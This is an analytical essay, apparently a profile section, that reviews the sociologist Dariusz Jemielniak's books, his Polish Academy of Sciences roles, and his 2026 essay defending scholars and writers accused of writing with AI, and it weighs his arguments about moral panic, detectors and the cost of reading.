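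Jemielniak and Przegalińska begin by objecting to the phrase "sharing economy", which first meant direct exchange without middlemen but came to include businesses that are middlemen themselves. Such a company may present itself as a neutral link between customers and the people who serve them, but its algorithms, rules and control of information give it power over both. Critics call this "platform capitalism". Jemielniak and Przegalińska reserve that term for the companies and use "gig economy" for the replacement of steady jobs with one-off commissions.

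These terms leave out people who cooperate online without buying or selling anything, and sometimes without making anything, such as fans who enjoy a programme together. The authors propose the name "collaborative society" for the wider development. They hold that people naturally tend to cooperate and that new technology has radically increased this tendency, in culture and social life as well as in the economy. Examples include Wikipedia, citizen science and political protest organised online.

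A serious objection is that this gives technology too much credit. Olson noticed signs of technological determinism in a passage of *Thick Big Data* about how technology had changed society, and the criticism applies at least as well here. Showing a radical increase in cooperation would require some measure of how much people cooperated before the internet, when they already ran trade unions, cooperatives and amateur scientific societies. In his own research on Wikipedia, Jemielniak traced cooperation to procedures that the volunteers had built up over years of quarrelling. Technology alone is unlikely to explain that cooperation, since many wikis use much the same software but have hardly any contributors.

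The concept also applies regardless of what people collaborate on. The opponents of vaccination whom Jemielniak was studying at the time collected stories and wrote a private wiki together, which makes them a collaborative society by this definition.

### *Anti-Science*

*Anti-Science* is a short book for general readers in Routledge's "Shortcuts" series. Apple Books gives its release date as 10 August 2026. It deals with the less hopeful side of "knowledge without gatekeepers", the title of its middle part, where Jemielniak puts a chapter on open collaboration beside one on patients who become experts.

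Taylor & Francis, which owns Routledge, set out the argument in *Scientific advancement has never been more prolific*. Science has become so specialised that even scientists cannot judge work outside their own fields. Everyone therefore has to trust that experts have good reasons for what they say, which Jemielniak calls "epistemic dependence". When fraud, retractions and corporate influence damage that trust, people turn to explanations that are easier to grasp, often stories. A parent's account of a child who fell ill after a vaccination is more vivid than statistics on thousands of children. Social media make the problem worse by rewarding outrage.

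Once people's views on a scientific question have become part of their political identity, more information may not change their minds. Jemielniak cites research in which partisan disagreement about climate change was greater among people with more scientific literacy. Someone who changes their mind on such a question risks losing friends and even family. He concludes that scientists have to earn trust, partly by taking seriously people's reasonable worries about the pharmaceutical industry and past scientific failures. He also wants accountable platforms, transparent political advertising and support for good journalism.

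This conflicts somewhat with the publisher's announcement of the book, which describes trust in science as collapsing and lower than ever. Jemielniak says of a vaccine-hesitant parent and a climate scientist that "they draw the boundaries of trust in different places". If he is right, some of the trust has moved to other patients or to a favourite website, and a survey question about scientists in general will not reveal much about where it went. The description on Apple Books recommends critical thinking and digital literacy, while the announcement plays down science education. The two are compatible if the aim is to teach people how to judge a source, but that is still education, and people may use the skill mainly against sources they already dislike.

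### The Academy and the European Institute

The Polish Academy of Sciences elected Jemielniak a corresponding member in 2019, when he was 44, and his membership began in 2020. He was the youngest person it had ever elected to that rank in the humanities and social sciences. The Academy is both a body of elected scholars and a network of research institutes, and there is continuing debate about the relationship between the two.

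In December 2022 its General Assembly elected him one of four vice-presidents. The president-elect, the biologist Marek Konarzewski, had proposed all four. The others were an econometrician, an oceanologist and a specialist in liquid metals. According to Polish Science, Konarzewski chose them for their experience in four areas:

- reform of the Academy and the law that governs it
- relations between the elected scholars and the institutes
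- the Academy's part in public debate, and its image
- cooperation with universities

Polish Science describes these as criteria for the whole group and does not assign an area to each person. Jemielniak's duties cannot be inferred from his research, which would best suit public debate, or from his being the only one of the four with a post at a business school. Kozminski University's *Prof. Dariusz Jemielniak to become Vice-President of the Polish Academy of Sciences* mentions that he was then leading a project on disinformation about climate change and medical treatment, including vaccination.

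In 2024 he also joined the governing board of the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, an EU body that supports partnerships between companies, universities and research centres. The Polish government's profile of Jemielniak lists the post alongside his vice-presidency.

Jemielniak's term at the Polish Academy of Sciences is about to end. The official election timetable, *Harmonogram wyborów Prezesa i wiceprezesów Polskiej Akademii Nauk w roku 2026*, gives the current term as 2023–2026, although the Academy's profile of him gives an end date of 2027. The next term begins in January 2027, according to Forum Akademickie's *Prof. Marek Konarzewski ponownie prezesem Polskiej Akademii Nauk* (2026).

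Konarzewski won a second term on 22 October 2026. He beat the biomedical engineer Adam Liebert by 120 votes to 99 in the second round, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Prof. Marek Konarzewski prezesem PAN na drugą kadencję* (2026). The assembly then decided to have five vice-presidents in the new term and to elect them on 10 December. As of 5 December 2026, that vote has not yet taken place. Konarzewski campaigned on continuity and there will be one more post, but Jemielniak must be re-elected to remain vice-president.

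## Generative AI in scholarship and business, 2023–2026

Jemielniak has co-written two guides to using AI, one for managers and one for academics. In December 2026 he followed them with an essay defending people who write with AI.

### Advice to managers

Cambridge University Press published Przegalińska and Jemielniak's *Strategizing AI in Business and Education* online on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The book mostly reflects the period before ChatGPT. They discuss GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, as one of the latest achievements in the field. Although the English title mentions education, the book is mainly about business.

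The introduction to the Polish edition, *AI w strategii* (2023) ("AI in strategy"), summarizes the book's advice chapter by chapter. It first warns about hype, citing a 2019 estimate that nearly half of the firms calling themselves AI companies had little to do with AI. It advises managers who want to adopt the technology to pick a few key areas and build on the data analysis their firm already does.

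Przegalińska and Jemielniak also revised Michael Porter's model of competition, in which a firm can compete through low costs, prestige or a focus on a well-defined group of customers. They thought AI might make focus the dominant strategy. Their advice on timing is harder to act on, because they warned that firms that wait may be too late and that those that stop after one or two unfinished pilot projects will not benefit from scale, but also that pioneers spend heavily without knowing whether they will profit. They expected any advantage from AI to fade as it became like the internet, which gives no firm an edge because every firm has it.

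The chapter on work assumes that collaboration between people and AI will matter more than automation. This was easy to believe with GPT-3, because people had to check and rework its output, as the authors had done for this book. A version of GPT-3 adapted for the purpose wrote parts of some chapters, and another OpenAI tool wrote the summary at the start of each chapter. The authors printed the generated passages in a different font, edited most of them and took responsibility for the final wording. Jemielniak wrote the prompts for the cover image.

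The book correctly predicted that writing with AI would become normal in the coming years. Setting the machine's passages in a different font was an unusually clear form of disclosure, but it works only if those passages can be separated from the author's. Even in this book, the font showed the source of each passage, but not who had chosen each word. It would be of little use to someone who discusses a draft with a chatbot for a week and rewrites every sentence.

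In another chapter, on hopes and fears about AI, Przegalińska and Jemielniak reject both utopias and doomsday scenarios, which they compare to scenes from *The Terminator*, as little help in understanding the changes under way. Their bibliography includes a more serious warning, *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines much more intelligent than people could escape human control. Their objection does not answer Bostrom, because a scenario that is useless to a manager planning a budget may still be likely enough to worry about. In the introduction they stress nearer dangers, such as deepfakes and the power of a few large companies whose models outsiders cannot inspect.

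### Advice to academics

Two years later Przegalińska and Jemielniak wrote *Using AI in Academic Writing and Research* (2025) with Eldar Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, and Artur Kurasiński, a technology entrepreneur. It is a 147-page practical guide with chapters on research, writing and publishing, data analysis, presentations, and regulation and ethics. The publisher says that AI can "revolutionize" academic work and that the advice is general enough to stay relevant for a few years. Jemielniak sat on the board of Campus AI that year, which gave him a commercial interest in the subject.

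The book also offers help with grant proposals, though advice that helps one applicant may hurt applicants as a group. The sociologist Michał Wróblewski described this problem in Krytyka Polityczna's *Artificial intelligence and the fears of academia* (2026). Applications to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, a prestigious EU research programme, rose significantly between 2022 and 2025. Funding agencies still have the same budgets and the best journals still publish the same number of articles, so a large increase in well-written submissions mainly lowers everyone's chances. Wróblewski also cites an analysis in which scientists who used AI tools published about three times as much as others. Part of that difference may be because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner.

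### The report on Poles

The weekly *Polityka* published Jemielniak's essay on 1 December 2026 as *Uczeni oberwali za użycie AI* ("Scholars took a beating for using AI"). Its popular-science site Pulsar followed a day later with *Czart zwany chatem, czyli ile jest warte pisanie z pomocą AI* ("A devil called chat, or what writing with AI is worth"). He starts with four people who came under attack in 2026 for using AI: a marketing professor, a Nobel laureate, a senior administrator at an American university and a statistician from Chicago. He complains that hardly anyone asked whether their texts were any good.

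Jemielniak calls the reaction against people accused of writing with a language model a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen described this pattern in the early 1970s, using the British response to two youth subcultures, the mods and the rockers. A community unites against a "folk devil" and reacts out of proportion to any demonstrated harm. Eventually people calm down and look for something else to be indignant about. Jemielniak thinks the accused writers are now the folk devil.

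Barbara Mróz-Gorgoń, a marketing professor and formerly the government's representative for promoting Poland's brand, co-wrote the report *Polaków portret własny* ("Poles' self-portrait"). It placed Katowice, a southern city, in the north of the country and presented *chlebowość*, roughly "breadness", as a profound idea, without quotation marks or context. Jemielniak says she was plainly negligent and that anyone would have caught such mistakes on a first reading, if anyone did read the report.

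He objects that the public was instead angry that "ChatGPT wrote it" and that the state had paid 200,000 zlotys for it. According to a ministry account described in the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, about 222,000 zlotys covered the whole branding project, including another report, workshops and focus groups. The self-portrait was not a separate item in the accounts.

The correction about the money is fair, although taxpayers still paid for a bad report. Jemielniak's other point is less convincing, because the report's origin and its quality were connected. A Polish author would be unlikely to put Katowice in the north, so the mistake suggested that nobody had read the generated text. Many people who complained that ChatGPT had written the report probably meant that nobody had read it before it was submitted.

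Mróz-Gorgoń made matters worse by saying that every second professor in the world uses AI. The spokesperson for the conference of Polish university rectors demanded that she apologise. More than two months before Jemielniak, Wróblewski had also written that the criticism was largely justified but surprisingly fierce. He suspected that academics feared a future in which individual authorship and knowledge no longer bring prestige. He admitted using language models himself to search the literature and translate his work into English.

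### Other accusations

The case of Jerry Falade, a first-time crime novelist, fits Cohen's pattern better. Minotaur Books offered more than $2 million for his book after an auction among 14 publishers. An editor grew suspicious after reading doubts about the book on a popular anonymous X account, and in July 2026 a literary agency withdrew it. Falade denies the accusation and nobody has published any evidence, but he lost the contract. A low opinion of the text can hardly be the reason, since so many publishers had competed for it.

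The two Americans are almost certainly Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, and Nicholas Polson of the University of Chicago. *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) describes both cases. After an AI detector flagged some of Schnell's published writing, he admitted that a language model had helped him but maintained that it had not replaced his research, judgement or authorship. A college committee found that he had undermined the college's "culture of integrity, honesty, and respect", and he resigned the next day. Reed Albergotti, the *Semafor* editor who first reported that the detector had flagged an article by Schnell, regretted the resignation and called the reaction a witch hunt.

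Polson's case is awkward for Jemielniak. Polson admitted that a model had helped him write hundreds of papers in 2026, which he had not clearly disclosed. Polson's critics did attack the quality of his work. The preprint site SSRN removed his papers, and he attributed the outrage to envy and a wish to copy his methods. These people also differ from Cohen's mods and rockers, because a provost or a government representative owes the public an account of how they work, and a teenager did not.

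### Use, quality and honesty

Jemielniak proposes asking separately whether an author used AI, whether the text is good, and whether the author was honest. Knowing that an author used AI is not enough to judge the text's quality. Honesty depends on whether the author followed the rules they had accepted and told the truth in any declaration about AI.

The report on Poles was bad, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Whether its writers were also dishonest depends on what they had promised the ministry. The Dartmouth committee's finding was about integrity, so one can accept it and still think Schnell's articles were good.

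The honesty test works less well without agreed rules, and Palmer reports that academics have not agreed on what AI help is acceptable. Zvezdelina Stankova, a mathematician at Berkeley, wrote an opinion piece that the detector Pangram rated as 33% AI-generated. She said she had used AI only for editing. Without a rule on how much AI editing is too much, it is hard to say what she would have had to declare.

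Krzysztof Pyrć, a virologist who heads the Foundation for Polish Science, thinks clear prohibitions are hard to write while AI is changing so fast. In Nauka w Polsce's *Prof. Krzysztof Pyrć* (2026), he says he would rather show scientists what is allowed. He sees nothing wrong with using AI to search the literature, shorten texts or check grammar. He objects when scientists accept its output uncritically or let it come up with their research questions, and he expects such questions to be derivative.

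Jemielniak is more permissive about using AI to develop ideas. His essay discusses the novelist and Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk, whom people scolded for discussing plots and ideas with a language model. He thinks she should use AI as much as she likes, as long as she stays in control, an approach called "Human+AI" that he credits to the entrepreneur Aureliusz Górski. He argues that her books will remain her own because outstanding writing departs skilfully from the standard, while a language model learns from what is typical. He says he will stop buying her books if she ever starts publishing what he could get from his own AI subscription.

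A model trained on typical text may still produce work that is not typical. By late September 2026, Krytyka Polityczna reported, OpenAI had announced that its model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Mathematicians who had been close to solving it, and who also used GPT models, feared that the breakthrough relied on their work. Novels differ from proofs, and credit for this proof is disputed, but it would still be risky to defend Tokarczuk's authorship by citing what models cannot do. Jemielniak's condition that she stay in control is a better defence, because it would still apply if models became excellent novelists.

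### Labels and almost-good prose

Jemielniak's main evidence that people judge a text by its origin instead of its quality is a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. Readers without literary training, who did not know that a language model had written some of the poems, rated those poems higher than the ones by poets. Poems labelled as AI-generated received lower ratings, regardless of who had written them. Jemielniak concludes that readers reward a story about how much work went into a text.

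The experiment supports his claim about the effect of labels but not his explanation for it. Readers may mark down a poem because they think it took no effort, because they expect machine poems to be bad, or because they feel cheated when nobody meant the words. Untrained readers of poetry are also not much like the specialists who review scientific papers, and they may have preferred the machine's poems because these were easier to follow.

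If a label lowers the rating of even a good text, authors who disclose their use of AI are at a disadvantage to those who conceal it and aren't caught. Palmer reports that fear of such bias already discourages many academics from disclosing.

Jemielniak explains the disgust in a phrase like "AI slop" using the uncanny valley, an idea from the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori. In 1970 Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the likeness is nearly perfect and sympathy turns to revulsion. Jemielniak suggests that text now has its own uncanny valley. People have always shrugged at bad writing, he says, but are repelled by text that is almost good: fluent, obliging, tidy and slightly off the point. Przegalińska had already co-written a 2018 study of the uncanny valley in conversations with chatbots.

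He presents this as a hypothesis, and the poetry experiment counts somewhat against it. If almost-human text were repellent in itself, readers should have disliked the machine's poems even without labels. The poems may have been too good to fall into the uncanny valley, or people may have since learned to recognize a machine's mannerisms, as Jemielniak thinks they have. A proper test would give readers texts that vary in how closely they resemble human writing, hide their origin, and see whether liking drops for those that are almost human.

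He doubts that anyone can reliably recognise machine writing by how it sounds, because only careless output is obvious. He is more positive about detection software. Early detectors often mistook essays by people writing in English as a second language for machine text, but he says that newer ones do much better, in an arms race with tools that disguise AI writing. Palmer is more sceptical and reports that detectors cannot reliably tell how much of a text AI wrote. This matters especially to scholars like Wróblewski, who use AI to translate their own work, because a detector that correctly finds a machine's phrasing in such an article still cannot show whose ideas it contains.

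### The cost of reading

The essay's most persuasive argument is economic. Generating a paragraph costs a fraction of a grosz, the Polish penny, but reading it takes as long as ever. Writing used to take more effort than reading, so writers had a reason to decide for themselves what was worth sending out. Now editors, reviewers and ordinary readers spend their own time doing that sorting.

Suppose, for example, that an editor needs ten minutes to judge a manuscript and half of all manuscripts are worth publishing. Finding a good one takes 20 minutes on average. If easier writing reduces the share of good manuscripts to one in twenty, finding one takes 200 minutes, even if there are as many good manuscripts as before.

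Jemielniak uses this harm to explain why *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* ban or narrowly limit the use of AI in producing their texts. But the argument also weakens his claim of a moral panic, because the harm is real, though it is spread over thousands of readers and hard to see in any single text. If there is a panic, it consists of holding Tokarczuk or Falade responsible for that harm.

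He adds that ingenuity and intellect used to be scarce, and compares them with diamonds. Synthetic stones became chemically indistinguishable from natural ones, and their wholesale price then fell by about 90% from 2018, according to the diamond company De Beers. Parkiet's *Co stoi za spadkiem cen diamentów do rekordowo niskiego poziomu?* (2026) shows that natural stones have lost value too, with a one-carat diamond averaging $3,898, 51% less than in 2021. If the comparison holds, proof that a person wrote something will protect only part of its value.

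### Whether origin matters in itself

The best argument against Jemielniak is that people often read to find out what somebody thinks. Tawnya Means, a consultant on AI in higher education whom Palmer quotes, says that people see writing as "a window into someone's mind and soul". A letter of condolence or a provost's opinion of his own college is worth less if the person who signed it did not think it through, however well written it is. Readers who later learn that AI helped may feel deceived even if every sentence is true.

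Jemielniak partly answers this by treating honesty as a separate question, since an author who makes a false declaration has done wrong however good the text is. His condition that Tokarczuk stay in control answers more of it, because it requires the work to express her decisions. Neither point addresses readers who were told nothing and assumed the words were the author's own.

He has a stronger reply for science. Readers can judge a paper by its data, code and peer review, and other researchers can repeat the work, so nobody has to guess the paper's worth from the hours its author spent writing. This argument, like his account of Wikipedia, relies on procedures more than on trust in individuals. Stankova defended her article partly by citing the 80 hours she had put into it, but readers can learn little from that about whether she was right.

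But those procedures take time, and the people who carry them out are losing it to writing that takes little effort to produce. Wróblewski notes that reviewers struggle to find time for careful reviews and that some also leave the reviewing to language models. An editor with 500 submissions cannot check the data in all of them and needs a quick way to decide which to read first. A reliable statement of how the authors used AI could help, even if it is not certain evidence of quality. Most people outside a field cannot check the data at all, as Jemielniak argues in *Anti-Science*, and have to rely on what they know about the author.
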